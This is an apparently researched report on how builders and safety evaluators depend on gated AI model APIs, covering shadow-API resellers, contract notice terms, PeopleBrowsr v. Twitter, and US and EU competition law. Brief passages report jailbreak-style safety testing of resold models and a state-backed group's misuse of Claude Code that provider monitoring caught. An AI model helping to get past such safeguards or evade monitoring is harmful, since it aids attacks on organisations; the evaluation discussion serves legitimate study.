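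In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that providers promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and report problems responsibly, and not to close their accounts for the testing itself. To decide who qualifies, they suggested using independent reviewers such as universities, or an appeals process for banned researchers. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. Burnat and Davidson make a similar recommendation for social media research.

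American law only partly protects researchers. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to support exempting AI testers from the ban on bypassing digital locks. It reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mostly from the companies' terms and control of accounts, which the exemption would not have changed.

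The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to what Longpre and colleagues wanted. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give some independent evaluators free access, and not to retaliate, legally or technically, against those who follow rules on privacy and disclosure. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused. The code is voluntary, each company can influence who counts as a suitable evaluator, and a safe harbour protects only people who already have access to the model.

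### Research on models of uncertain identity

People without official access sometimes buy it from unofficial resellers. These services, called shadow APIs, claim to pass requests to a well-known model through the reseller's own account, but don't document the route. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) investigates how many researchers use shadow APIs and whether they get the models they pay for.

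They began with papers from two major 2024 conferences and found 2,113 that had published their code. Of these, 92 used language models through APIs, and 21 of the 92 sent requests to at least one shadow API. They then searched other public code for the same addresses and found 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Most of the authors worked in places such as China, where OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer access. The low price also attracted some users.

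Zhang and colleagues then compared three popular services with the official APIs on eight models each. One of their tests, fingerprinting, compares a service's answers to a fixed set of questions with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers most resembled a different model. In a trial where the researchers knew the true model, fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3 percent of services that supplied the model they claimed to. At that rate, false flags would account for fewer than one of the 11.

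The test is less reliable at identifying which model replaced the advertised one. GPT-5 from two of the services looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet scored within eight points of the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics. A model that small should have done far worse. Fingerprinting may have identified the wrong substitute, or the services may have sent different questions to different models.

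A model that passed the identity test could still answer poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed on all three services but got only about 37 percent of medical exam questions right, compared with 84 percent on Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers saved money by switching off most of the model's reasoning. More expensive services did not give more accurate answers.

The differences also affected safety results. The researchers attacked the models with requests disguised to get past their safeguards, then scored the harm in the answers from 0 to 1. Against one attack, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and the resold versions scored about 0.67. Someone testing only a resold version would have reported that Google's model resisted the attack better than it did. For GPT-5 mini, one service gave more harmful answers than OpenAI's API under a different attack, though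 both scores were very low.

Two of the 17 services closed during the study, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote their paper. Fifteen of the 17 belonged to individuals who did not clearly identify themselves, so customers had nobody to hold responsible. Studies that used the four closed services are now harder to repeat than the Codex papers were in 2023, because nobody knows for certain which models produced the results. The detailed tests covered only three services in late 2025, so the other 14 may be better or worse.

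### How dependence affects oversight

Gated access lets a provider watch for misuse across every product built on its model. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations. It had noticed the activity in September, closed the accounts and warned the organisations affected. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would have had no record to examine.

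The group broke into a few of its targets before Anthropic stopped it. That is good evidence that monitoring catches some attacks, but it doesn't show how many it misses. Providers choose which cases to publish, and outsiders cannot see the accounts that monitoring missed.

Restrictions can also push people toward channels the provider can't easily monitor. The 187 papers are the clearest evidence, since most of their authors worked in places where official access is restricted and used resellers instead. A reseller mixes many customers' requests in one account, so the provider can't easily tell them apart. The three services that Zhang and colleagues tested were also less reliable than the official APIs. Social media researchers responded in much the same way when official access ended. Joanne Hinds, a co-author of *Platform-controlled social media APIs threaten open science* (Davidson,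 Wischerath and colleagues, 2023), warned that the closures were pushing people to abandon projects or collect data outside official channels, and some researchers did both.

There is less evidence that unreliable access drives builders to unmonitored models. Most of the builders in earlier sections could switch to another monitored model, as Windsurf could with Google's Gemini. People whom every major provider excludes have the strongest reason to use an unmonitored model, and researchers and companies in China make up a large part of that group.

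Whether it is safer to exclude a dangerous user depends on what that user does next. Suppose that monitoring prevents a share c of the harm the person would cause with the gated model, and that an unmonitored substitute would let them cause a share w of that harm. Excluding them reduces the harm only if

w < 1 − c.

If monitoring prevents half of the harm (c = 0.5), exclusion helps when the substitute is 30 percent as dangerous as the gated model (w = 0.3) and backfires when it is 70 percent as dangerous (w = 0.7). This assumes that the person would otherwise stay on the monitored service. Better open-weight models raise w, so exclusion, like withdrawal, becomes less effective over time. Only the providers have the data to estimate c, and they can't count misuse they failed to notice. Excluding an honest researcher or security team, such as the Glasswing members who lost Mythos 5 for weeks,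 prevents no harm.

Dependence also affects what critics can safely publish. Mimizuka and colleagues borrow the phrase "independence by permission" from a study of Meta's work with academics on the 2020 US election. Those academics could publish freely but depended on Meta for the data. Companies have sometimes withdrawn access from critics. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. Facebook cited its privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, but a senior official at the agency publicly rejected that explanation. Burnat and Davidson found that the projects TikTok approved dealt mainly with user behaviour or the platform's benefits, though they could see only a few of TikTok's decisions.

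There is little public evidence that AI developers have punished safety evaluators in the same way, and some evaluators with special access have published unwelcome results. But an evaluator that softened a report to keep its access would leave no public trace, so the lack of known cases is only modestly reassuring. Researchers can avoid this problem by studying open-weight models, which nobody can take away from them. However, their findings may not hold for the more capable gated models that most people use, whose risks the public most needs to understand.

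Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act addresses researchers' dependence on platforms for non-public data by having a regulator approve the researcher and hold the platform accountable. By contrast, evaluators of gated AI models usually have to ask the company that made the model for access.

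## What builders can secure through substitutes and contracts

A safety evaluator needs access to one particular model, but a builder's product can often run on another. Builders can therefore prepare for a cutoff by making it quicker to switch models, or they can try to get the provider to promise them more time.

### Several providers behind one interface

Model APIs all take text and return text, so a builder can put a layer of its own code between its product and the providers. The layer translates each request into the format of the provider the builder has chosen. If that provider returns an error, the layer can try another. Some companies sell this layer as a service, called a gateway, which saves work but adds one more company that could cut the builder off.

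The layer solves only the problem of format, and the lease app's instructions may still work badly on another model. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Melanie Sclar, Yejin Choi and colleagues found that trivial changes in a prompt's layout could greatly change a model's accuracy, and that the layout that suited one model was a poor guide to what suited another. They tested older models, and newer ones probably cope better.

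To have a substitute ready, the developer must keep a second set of instructions, run the test leases through both models and send some live requests to the second provider. The live requests help raise the developer's quota, since providers usually give new accounts low quotas and increase them as customers spend. A developer that moves all its users to a new account in one day may get rate-limit errors (HTTP 429) instead of answers.

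Few builders switched providers. In a mid-2025 Menlo Ventures survey of builders, 11 percent had changed providers in the previous year, 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same provider, and 23 percent had changed nothing. Providers' market shares still shifted quickly, probably because companies put new projects on a different model and left old ones where they were.

A working second provider protects a builder when the first one revokes access, raises prices or retires a model. It also helps when a government order applies to only one company, as with Fable 5. It helps less when many builders switch at once, since a provider short of chips can't serve all of a competitor's customers.

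### Cloud resellers and customers' own keys

A builder that buys the same model through a cloud company doesn't have to rewrite its prompts. This option became more useful in April 2026, when OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud, according to the Vietnamese site index.vn. Microsoft's cloud still normally gets new OpenAI products first.

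A reseller helps if the model's developer closes the builder's direct account or runs short of capacity. Windsurf found some Claude capacity this way in 2025, though not enough. The builder must follow the reseller's rules as well as the developer's. For example, an older version of Anthropic's terms for Amazon Bedrock customers required them to follow Amazon's policies too. A reseller doesn't help if the developer withdraws the model itself, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5 for every customer.

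If customers supply their own API keys, the product can survive the closure of the builder's account. But in its services agreement, OpenAI forbids customers to buy, sell or transfer keys "from, to, or with a third party." A customer who pastes a key into a builder's software might seem to break that rule, especially if the builder's servers store the key. However, OpenAI planned to let Cursor's users connect their own keys, which suggests it tolerates the practice.

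Having customers use their own API keys only passes a price rise on to them, and they may then cancel. Those keys also stop working for a model on the same day as everyone else's when the provider retires it or a government orders it off the market.

### Open-weight models

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best gated ones by an average of four months, according to a capabilities index from the research group Epoch AI. The gap in score was similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October, Epoch AI estimated a longer lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

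A builder will probably see a bigger drop than these averages suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Model developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, but they haven't seen a builder's own task, so it is more like a private test.

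The lag matters less when an older model was already good enough for the product. If the lease app worked well on the best gated model of a year ago, an open-weight model can probably run it now. A four-month lag is a serious problem for a coding tool whose customers compare it with Claude Code every week. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation, while gated developers may pull ahead elsewhere by training directly on users' feedback.

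Several companies often host the same open-weight model and sell access by the token. A builder can move between these hosts without changing the model, which avoids most of the loss from switching. The builder should still test each host, since some run compressed copies to save money.

A builder can also rent machines and run a model itself, but it pays for them even when nobody is using the product. If a model needs eight chips at $2 an hour each, they cost $11,520 for a 30-day month, while the lease app's output cost $2,550 a month at the lowest API price.

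Of these substitutes, only open weights would survive an order covering every gated frontier model at once, because no provider could switch off a downloaded copy. A government could still forbid companies to use the model, which is more likely in the United States because the strongest open models are Chinese. The model's developer may also stop publishing weights. The builder would keep its old model, but its competitors would move on to better ones.

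### What notice is worth

Suppose a product earns g a month, moving it to a substitute takes m months, and the provider gives n months' notice. If the builder starts work at once and earns nothing between the cutoff and the end of the move, it loses about

g × (m − n),

or nothing if the notice is longer than the move. The table applies this to the notice that five groups of builders and users got. It gives the loss in months of earnings, first for a move that takes three months and then for one that takes six.

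| Who lost access | Notice | Loss, 3-month move | Loss, 6-month move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo (2023) | 1 month | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| PeopleBrowsr (2012) | 4.2 months | 0 | 1.8 |
| Windsurf (2025) | under 1 week | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| Cursor (2026) | 2.5 months | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Fable 5 users (2026) | none | 3.0 | 6.0 |

The real losses differed from the calculated ones, because the calculation assumes that a substitute exists and that the product depends entirely on what it lost. Nobody else sold Reddit's posts, so Apollo could not switch to another supplier. More notice would only have given its developer time to raise prices or wind down.

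Cursor offered models from several companies, and OpenAI's accounted for 5 percent of its traffic. If Cursor's earnings were split the same way, a three-month move away from OpenAI would have cost it 5 percent of half a month's earnings, or about 18 hours' worth. In the end, OpenAI never cut Cursor off. Fable 5 returned in less than three weeks, which limited the loss for anyone who waited, and many users could switch to Opus 4.8 in the meantime.

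For other builders the estimate is too low, because some customers who leave during an outage don't come back.

The formula also gives a rough value for keeping a second model ready. Suppose a product earns $50,000 a month, and preparation cuts the time needed to switch models from three months to half a month. The loss from a cutoff without notice then falls from $150,000 to $25,000. If such a cutoff has a 5 percent chance each year, the preparation saves an average of $6,250 a year, which may be less than the testing costs.

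Retirements are a better reason to prepare for a move to another model. A builder that gets two months' notice but needs three months to move loses a month's earnings, or $50,000, each time its provider retires the model, while a prepared builder loses nothing. Many models now last little more than a year, so retirements can justify preparing even if the builder never expects a dispute with its provider.

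### PeopleBrowsr v. Twitter

PeopleBrowsr went to court to get more time with the Firehose, Twitter's stream of every public tweet. The San Francisco company relied on the stream to tell businesses and government agencies how people reacted to products and which users had the most influence. Under a June 2010 agreement, it paid Twitter the greater of a minimum monthly fee and 25 percent of its gross revenue, according to The Next Web's *PeopleBrowsr sues Twitter over Firehose access, gets injunction* (2012). This came to more than $1 million a year.

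On 25 July 2012 Twitter emailed PeopleBrowsr that its access would end on 30 November. In a statement quoted in Research Live's *PeopleBrowsr wins temporay injunction against Twitter*, Twitter argued that their agreement ran for one year, after which either company could leave on 30 days' notice. Twitter wanted customers like PeopleBrowsr to buy from two resellers, Gnip and DataSift. PeopleBrowsr objected that the resellers offered only a small fraction of the data, and that Twitter had told them not to supply PeopleBrowsr.

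PeopleBrowsr had promised its customers more than Twitter had promised PeopleBrowsr. Techdirt's *PeopleBrowsr Gets Temporary Restraining Order Against Twitter* quotes a list from the complaint that includes a three-year, $3 million contract with a defence contractor and three others worth $300,000 to $400,000 each.

The company sued Twitter in a California state court on 27 November 2012, accusing it of interfering with existing contracts and future business and of competing unfairly under state law. It also claimed promissory estoppel, a doctrine that lets a court enforce a promise someone reasonably relied on, even if the promise was not part of a contract. The company cited as evidence Twitter's statements over several years about keeping an open ecosystem. On 28 November the court issued a temporary restraining order that stopped Twitter from closing the stream, and scheduled a fuller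 hearing for January.

Twitter replied that the court was forcing it to do business with a partner it no longer wanted. Its lawyers wrote that PeopleBrowsr "wishes it had a longer contract, but it doesn't", Courthouse News reported. Twitter also complained about unpaid fees, which it expected to reach $550,000 by the end of November, according to a passage from its filing that a reader posted under Techdirt's article. Techdirt blamed PeopleBrowsr for signing a contract with a termination clause and relying on vague remarks about openness.

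Twitter then moved the case to federal court, arguing that the unfair competition claim was really a federal antitrust claim. In *PeopleBrowsr, Inc. et al v. Twitter, Inc*, Judge Edward Chen (2013) sent it back to state court in March and made Twitter pay the legal costs PeopleBrowsr had incurred because of the move. He suspected that Twitter had been looking for a more sympathetic court.

The companies settled on 25 April 2013. PeopleBrowsr kept the Firehose until the end of that year and agreed to buy the data from a reseller afterwards, according to the lawyers Lawrence and Bakale in *PeopleBrowsr Wins Round One Against Twitter*. The financial terms stayed secret. The Next Web's *Twitter settles lawsuit with Peoplebrowsr over firehose data* (2013) reported that the settlement ended the restraining orders and the lawsuit, and PeopleBrowsr could not bring the same claims again.

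PeopleBrowsr gained 13 more months of notice, for a total of about seventeen, without proving that Twitter had done anything unlawful.

The case set no precedent on access to data. A temporary restraining order keeps things as they are until a court can hear the arguments, and a trial court's order does not bind other courts. Judge Chen's opinion decided only which court should hear the case, not Twitter's request to dismiss it. The parties settled before any judge ruled on whether Twitter's public statements could override the 30-day clause.

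If a provider broke its published retirement policy, as OpenAI did when it gave 92 days' notice for GPT-4.1 instead of six months, an AI builder could point to a more definite promise than PeopleBrowsr could. But the builder would face the same difficulty as PeopleBrowsr if its signed contract let the provider give less notice.

### What the standard terms promise

#### Ending the contract

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the company can end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice, the same notice period that Twitter had. Anthropic can end the agreement immediately if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits it from serving the customer. A customer accused of a serious breach gets 30 days to fix it.

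The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement gives customers more security during a paid term. OpenAI can end the agreement if the customer becomes insolvent or doesn't fix a serious breach within 30 days, but it has no general right to end it early. Most of this protection goes to customers who sign for a year. OpenAI can decline to renew at the end of the term with 30 days' notice.

If OpenAI makes a change that seriously reduces what its service can do, it must tell the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to leave, which is hardly enough time to test another model. The January 2026 version of the terms still had this clause, and ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, found that version in place in October.

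Google Cloud offers the longest notice. Google (2026) promises at least 12 months before it discontinues a service or an important function, unless it supplies a materially similar replacement. Google might argue that a newer Gemini model is such a replacement, in which case a builder could not count on the 12 months. ConductAtlas records a September 2026 change that lets Google end the contract immediately over a serious breach that it reasonably considers impossible to fix.

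#### Suspension

Anthropic may suspend a customer without ending the contract if it sees a risk to its services, if the customer or any of its users breaks the rules, or if supplying the customer would become materially more expensive. It may also do so if one of its own suppliers cuts it off. It must make reasonable efforts to give notice, but it accepts no liability for any resulting losses. The cost clause is the most troubling for builders because a shortage of chips could arguably trigger it.

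OpenAI can suspend service on narrower grounds, namely a legal requirement, a breach by the customer, or a security emergency. It commits to limiting a security suspension to what the emergency requires. According to ConductAtlas's summary, Google Cloud customers who break its usage rules get 24 hours to fix the problem before Google can suspend them. In 2024 Google added a separate section on suspension over generative AI safety and abuse.

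#### Prices

OpenAI's published price changes take effect after 14 days. Its consumer subscribers get 30 days' notice of a price increase, according to ConductAtlas' *30 Days Notice for Subscription Price Increases*, so a company that depends on OpenAI for its income may get less warning than a ChatGPT subscriber. Customers with a fixed-term order can buy more at their existing price until the term ends, unless the order provides otherwise.

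Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) gives developers 30 days from the day Google posts a change. Google Cloud can change its fees at any time unless the customer has a written agreement that fixes them. Anthropic's new rates take effect 30 days after it posts them or when the customer receives notice, whichever comes first. Read literally, this term means Anthropic could bring in a new price sooner by emailing the customer.

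#### Remedies

A builder that proves its provider broke the contract will struggle to recover its losses. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and the cost of buying a substitute, and limit other damages to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If Anthropic wrongly cut off access without the promised 30 days' notice, a builder whose product earns $50,000 a month could not claim that month's profit.

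OpenAI's agreement has similar limits but lifts them for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, so a builder that could prove a deliberate breach might recover more. Both companies send disputes to private arbitration, so a court is unlikely to settle the questions that PeopleBrowsr raised. Anthropic's terms still let either side ask for equitable relief, such as an order that keeps access open, but that order might protect a builder only until a valid 30-day notice ran out.

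### What a stability guarantee would contain

A guarantee would have to cover prices, capacity and quality as well as access, because a provider that can't close an account could still make the model too slow or expensive to use. A short one might contain these clauses:

- The provider gives six months' notice before it ends the contract without cause or retires a model, and includes new general releases in what it supplies during that time.
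- It raises token prices by no more than an agreed percentage a year, and keeps the builder's quota at the level the builder has been using.
- It serves the exact dated version the builder chose until the end of the notice period, and never reroutes requests without the builder's consent. It may fix a safety problem sooner if it tells the builder what changed.
- It cuts off access immediately only to obey the law, to stop an attack or serious misuse, or after the builder ignores a warning about unpaid bills. It limits the cutoff to the affected users or functions where it can, explains its reason in writing and restores access once the problem ends.
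- It keeps the old and new models running side by side, gives the builder free credits to compare them, and lets it export its stored conversations and training examples.
- If it breaks these promises, it pays a fixed sum for each month of missing notice.

The notice clause covers new models because OpenAI withheld Astra from Cursor even during the notice period. Higher costs, competition and takeover rumours are not grounds for immediate cutoff. A provider could still leave after a rival bought the builder, but it would have to give full notice or agree to limits on how the new owner could use its output.

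A contract should cap the price instead of fixing it. Token prices for a given level of ability have mostly fallen, so a builder that locked in today's price for three years could end up paying more than its competitors. Minimum spending commitments carry the same risk. If an OpenAI customer's agreement ends early, the customer must immediately pay the rest of its commitment, unless it ended the agreement because of OpenAI's breach.

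The builder may be unable to collect under the payment clause unless the contract exempts that clause from its limits on liability. A builder using OpenAI also has to check which document prevails, because OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) override the customer's agreement wherever the two conflict. A standard clause could therefore override a negotiated promise unless the contract states that its own terms take precedence.

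### What it would cost, and who gets one

The main cost to providers of giving longer notice would be the chips that old models occupy. Suppose one copy of a retiring model uses the same eight chips as in the earlier example, at $11,520 a month, and its last customers pay $3,000 a month. Keeping it running for six extra months would lose the provider $51,120. If chips are short, the provider also gives up new business. At Anthropic's average of about 15 cents in serving costs per dollar of revenue, the eight chips could bring in $76,800 a month from customers of a newer model.

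A price ceiling would expose the provider to rising costs, and a promise to keep supplying a model could make some providers slower to open access, for the reason Farrell and Weiser gave. Safety is the strongest reason to leave providers some freedom, so the guarantee needs to let them cut off access immediately for serious misuse.

Providers change their terms for buyers they want badly enough. The contract that Anthropic offers American government agencies through a reseller limits the agencies' data-protection duties to those under federal law. A small builder has much less to offer. If it spends $1,000 a month and the provider keeps 85 cents of each dollar after serving costs, the provider makes $10,200 a year from it. A few days of lawyers' time could use up most of that. The builder also can't threaten to take away much revenue, and may not be able to afford the minimum spend that providers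 ask for in exchange for better terms.

Providers may also be suspicious of builders who insist on a guarantee against being cut off, because companies planning to compete with their provider or sell themselves to a rival have the most reason to want one. Providers can't easily tell these companies from cautious ones with no such plans, so they may refuse both or charge both a high price.

Even a large customer may fail to get stable terms, as PeopleBrowsr and Cursor did. A small builder's best chance is a promise the provider makes to everyone, because the provider can spread the cost of drafting it across all its customers. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish minimum notice periods for model retirements. They could write those periods into their standard contracts without negotiation, but they would lose the freedom to give less notice when chips run short.

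## What the law requires and what has been proposed

A builder that cannot negotiate a guarantee has only the protection that the law gives every customer, which in the United States is very little. The European Union has more rules on how large technology companies treat their business customers, but lawmakers wrote most of them for cloud computing, online marketplaces and messaging apps, and it is often unclear whether they cover AI models.

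### When a monopolist may refuse to supply a rival

Antitrust lawyers call a dominant company's decision not to supply a rival a refusal to deal. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against monopolies, usually allows it. The leading case is the Supreme Court's 2004 decision in *Verizon v. Trinko*. Verizon owned local telephone lines in New York, and a telecommunications law required it to let competitors use them. A law firm that bought its phone service from a competitor complained that Verizon handled competitors' orders badly to stop them from growing. The court held that the alleged conduct did not break antitrust law, regardless of what the telecommunications law required.

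Judge James Boasberg gives three reasons for the rule in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Facebook, Inc.* (2021). Forced sharing gives a company less reason to build something new, and gives rivals less reason to build their own version. It also requires courts to set the price and other terms, which judges are badly equipped to do. And it gives competitors a chance to collude. Boasberg accepts that refusing to share can harm competition, but American courts consider forced sharing the greater risk.

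The exception comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case. One company owned three of the four ski areas at Aspen, Colorado, and had long sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. The ticket made money for both companies and skiers liked it, but the larger company ended it. The smaller company offered to buy the larger one's tickets at full retail price to recreate the joint ticket, and the larger one refused. The Court let a verdict against the larger company stand because a jury could reasonably conclude that the company had given up sales to damage its rival.

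Lower courts have turned *Aspen Skiing* into a test. A refusal breaks the law only if all of these are true:

- The monopolist had chosen to deal with the rival, presumably at a profit, and then stopped.
- It still sells the same product to other customers in a similar position.
- It gave up short-term profit, and the only conceivable reason was to earn more later by driving out competition.

### How the rule applied to Facebook's API

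The Federal Trade Commission's case against Facebook tested whether this exception could protect developers. Judge Boasberg ruled in June 2021 that Facebook's general policy of denying its API to competitors was lawful. The FTC had argued that the policy deterred developers from adding features that might compete with Facebook, but Boasberg concluded that Facebook had no antitrust duty to avoid deterring them.

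Facebook's refusal to supply Vine was lawful too, because it cut Vine off within hours of its launch and so had no earlier dealings to end. Boasberg thought Facebook might have broken the law by cutting off apps already using its API. But the FTC had sued under a provision that allows an injunction only when a company is breaking the law or is about to. The last revocation the FTC listed was in 2013, seven years before the lawsuit, and Facebook had dropped the policy in 2018.

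The FTC could have challenged past conduct through its own administrative proceedings, and the Justice Department has broader power to seek injunctions. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a recent revocation could break the law. It also gives providers an odd incentive to refuse rivals from the start, because supplying a rival for years and then stopping carries more legal risk. On this reasoning, OpenAI took less legal risk by withholding Astra, which it had never sold to Cursor, than by ending Cursor's access to older models.

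A provider has a weaker legal position if it tries to control whom its customers deal with. In 1951 the Supreme Court ruled against an Ohio newspaper, the *Lorain Journal*, which had refused to sell advertising to businesses that also advertised on a new radio station. Boasberg wrote that Facebook could plausibly have broken the law if it had made developers promise not to work with other social networks. However, its rules only limited what developers could do with Facebook's own API. By the same logic, a dominant model provider would run a serious legal risk if it dropped code editors for offering a rival's model. Anthropic's ban on using Claude to build competing products looks safer, because it restricts only the use of Claude.

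#### The judgment for Meta

The FTC filed a new complaint that relied on Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and Boasberg let the part about those purchases go to trial. In November 2025 he ruled for the company, by then called Meta. The public version of his opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), rests only on the conclusion that Meta does not have a monopoly now.

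Boasberg measured market share mainly by the time people spend on each app. Meta had about 30 percent of a market that included TikTok and YouTube, and 54 percent without YouTube. The Supreme Court has never found a monopoly at a share below 75 percent, and lower courts generally look for at least 70. Meta's share was also falling. A monopoly in 2013 would not have been enough, because the FTC can obtain an injunction only against a present or imminent violation.

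The FTC announced in January 2026 that it would appeal. Meta pointed out in August that friends' posts now make up less than 15 percent of Facebook's news feed and 5 percent of Instagram's (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). The US Chamber of Commerce and others filed briefs supporting Meta (Law360, *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*). In October the FTC was still urging the appeals court to revive the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026). An FTC win would not help developers directly, since the appeal concerns Meta's purchases and not the API.

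#### What this means for model providers

A builder suing a model provider would probably lose at the first step, because no provider appears to have a monopoly. Menlo puts Anthropic's share at 40 percent and a16z puts OpenAI's at 56 percent, both well below 70 percent. A builder could argue for a narrower market, such as models for writing code, where Ramzanali and Rajan cite a combined share of 86 percent for the three largest companies. But under Section 2, one company normally has to hold the monopoly by itself.

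If a court had found that Anthropic had a monopoly in 2025, Windsurf could have shown that Anthropic used to supply it and still supplied other code editors. But it would have struggled to show that Anthropic gave up profit solely to hurt a rival. In the earlier formula, the provider loses m, its monthly profit on the tokens each of the builder's customers uses. When chips are scarce, the provider can sell the same capacity to somebody else, so m is close to zero. A shortage therefore gives the provider an innocent explanation and removes the sacrifice the court would look for.

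OpenAI would have lost some sales by acting on its notice to Cursor, which is closer to what the ski company did. But OpenAI had evidence that one of Cursor's sister companies had trained on its models' output. The exception does not apply if fear of further copying is a conceivable reason for the refusal.

The courts are also slow. The FTC's case took five years to reach judgment, and the market had changed greatly by then. The lead among AI models can change several times in that period. American law requires proof of a lasting monopoly, so it is poorly suited to the short periods of power that Ramzanali and Rajan call serial monopoly, even if they are right about the harm.

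### European rules on ending access

#### The Data Act

The EU's Data Act makes it easier to change cloud providers. Since September 2025, customers have been able to switch on two months' notice and move their data and other assets within 30 days, according to The Next Web. From January 2027, providers may not charge for the switch.

Nobody has ruled on whether a model API is a service the Act covers. The definition of a covered service refers to on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources that can grow or shrink with the customer's needs. A model API fits that description fairly well, since the lease app's developer obtains computing from the provider's shared servers one request at a time. But the developer is paying mainly for a model, which is less obviously a computing resource.

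If the Act applies, a builder could take its stored conversations and training examples to another provider, but not the model's weights, which belong to the original provider. The right to leave on two months' notice might weaken the multi-year deals that Anthropic wants from large customers, although the Act doesn't clearly forbid a charge for ending such a deal early.

The Act would not have helped Cursor, because these rules protect only customers who choose to leave their provider. The Next Web wrote, "Nobody drafted for a supplier walking out." That is true of the switching rules, but another chapter of the Data Act comes close to covering this case. It covers terms that one company imposes on another in a contract about access to data, and it presumes that a right to end the contract at unreasonably short notice is unfair unless there are serious grounds. A court must consider whether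 the customer can switch to a comparable service and how much money the customer would lose. PeopleBrowsr's contract with Twitter, which Twitter could end on 30 days' notice, is the kind of agreement this chapter is meant for. A contract for a model's answers is much harder to describe as a contract about access to data.

#### The platform-to-business regulation

The EU's platform-to-business regulation, which has applied since July 2020, requires a platform to give a business at least 30 days' notice before ending its service, and to state its specific reasons. The business must be able to contest the decision through the platform's internal complaints procedure. The platform can end service without the 30 days' notice if the law requires it to, or if the business has repeatedly broken the platform's terms. Platforms must also disclose whether they favor their own products over those of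 other businesses, but the regulation does not forbid them from doing so.

These duties would help builders, but the regulation covers search engines and services that help businesses reach consumers, such as app stores and marketplaces. The company that sells the lease app finds its own customers and uses the model only to answer their questions, so its model provider is not a platform in this sense. A builder that offers an app inside ChatGPT has a better claim to protection, because OpenAI connects it with consumers.

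In November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of a package to simplify digital law, since newer laws overlap with it. The proposal would keep a few provisions for a transitional period because other laws refer to them. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve the proposal.

#### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on companies that the Commission names as gatekeepers, but only for listed types of service. The list includes search engines, social networks, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but not AI models. By 2024 the Commission had named seven gatekeepers: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta, Microsoft and Booking. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them.

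Builders who buy models through Amazon or Microsoft might get more protection, since the Commission opened investigations in November 2025 into whether the Act should cover the two companies' cloud services. If it does, neither company could use its customers' private data to compete with those customers. But the duty to offer businesses access on fair and non-discriminatory terms applies only to app stores, search engines and social networks, so a cloud company could still stop selling a model.

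#### Ordinary competition law

Article 102 of the EU's founding treaty forbids companies to abuse a dominant position and reaches further than the American rule. EU courts presume that a company with half the market is dominant, and the Commission considers dominance unlikely below 40 percent. Anthropic's share in Menlo's survey is 40 percent, though the survey covers only American buyers.

The EU's highest court takes a stricter view than American law of companies that open a platform and then exclude someone. Google had kept an Italian app for finding electric-car chargers off Android Auto, its software for car screens. In February 2025 the court held that a dominant company that built a platform for outside developers can break the law by refusing one of them access, even if that developer could survive without it. The company may refuse if access would endanger the platform's security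 or is technically impossible. The developer doesn't need to have had access before, so the ruling would help a European company in Vine's position, while American law does not.

It also gives companies a reason never to open a platform, as Farrell and Weiser warned, though a model provider that kept its API closed might give up most of its revenue.

### Meta's exclusion of rival assistants from WhatsApp

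Regulators have already used Article 102 to reopen an API for AI companies, though in this case the AI companies were the developers relying on the API and the provider was a messaging service. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, has a business API that lets companies such as travel agents exchange messages with customers. Until January 2026, AI assistants could also use it. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026), the EU's competition commissioner named ChatGPT, Perplexity and two smaller assistants, Luzia and Poke, among those that had used the API.

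In October 2025 Meta changed its WhatsApp terms to exclude general-purpose assistants made by other companies, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*. Meta's own assistant remained. Italy's competition authority acted first, ordering Meta in December 2025 to suspend the new terms in Italy while it investigated. The European Commission opened its own investigation that month and told Meta in February 2026 that it was considering a temporary order, according to the Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026).

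Meta then offered rivals access for a fee. Ribera said the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors", as Chan (2026) reports in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access. Meta had five working days to bring back the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, according to Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants*. The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, and Meta could face a fine of up to 10 percent of its annual revenue if it disobeys.

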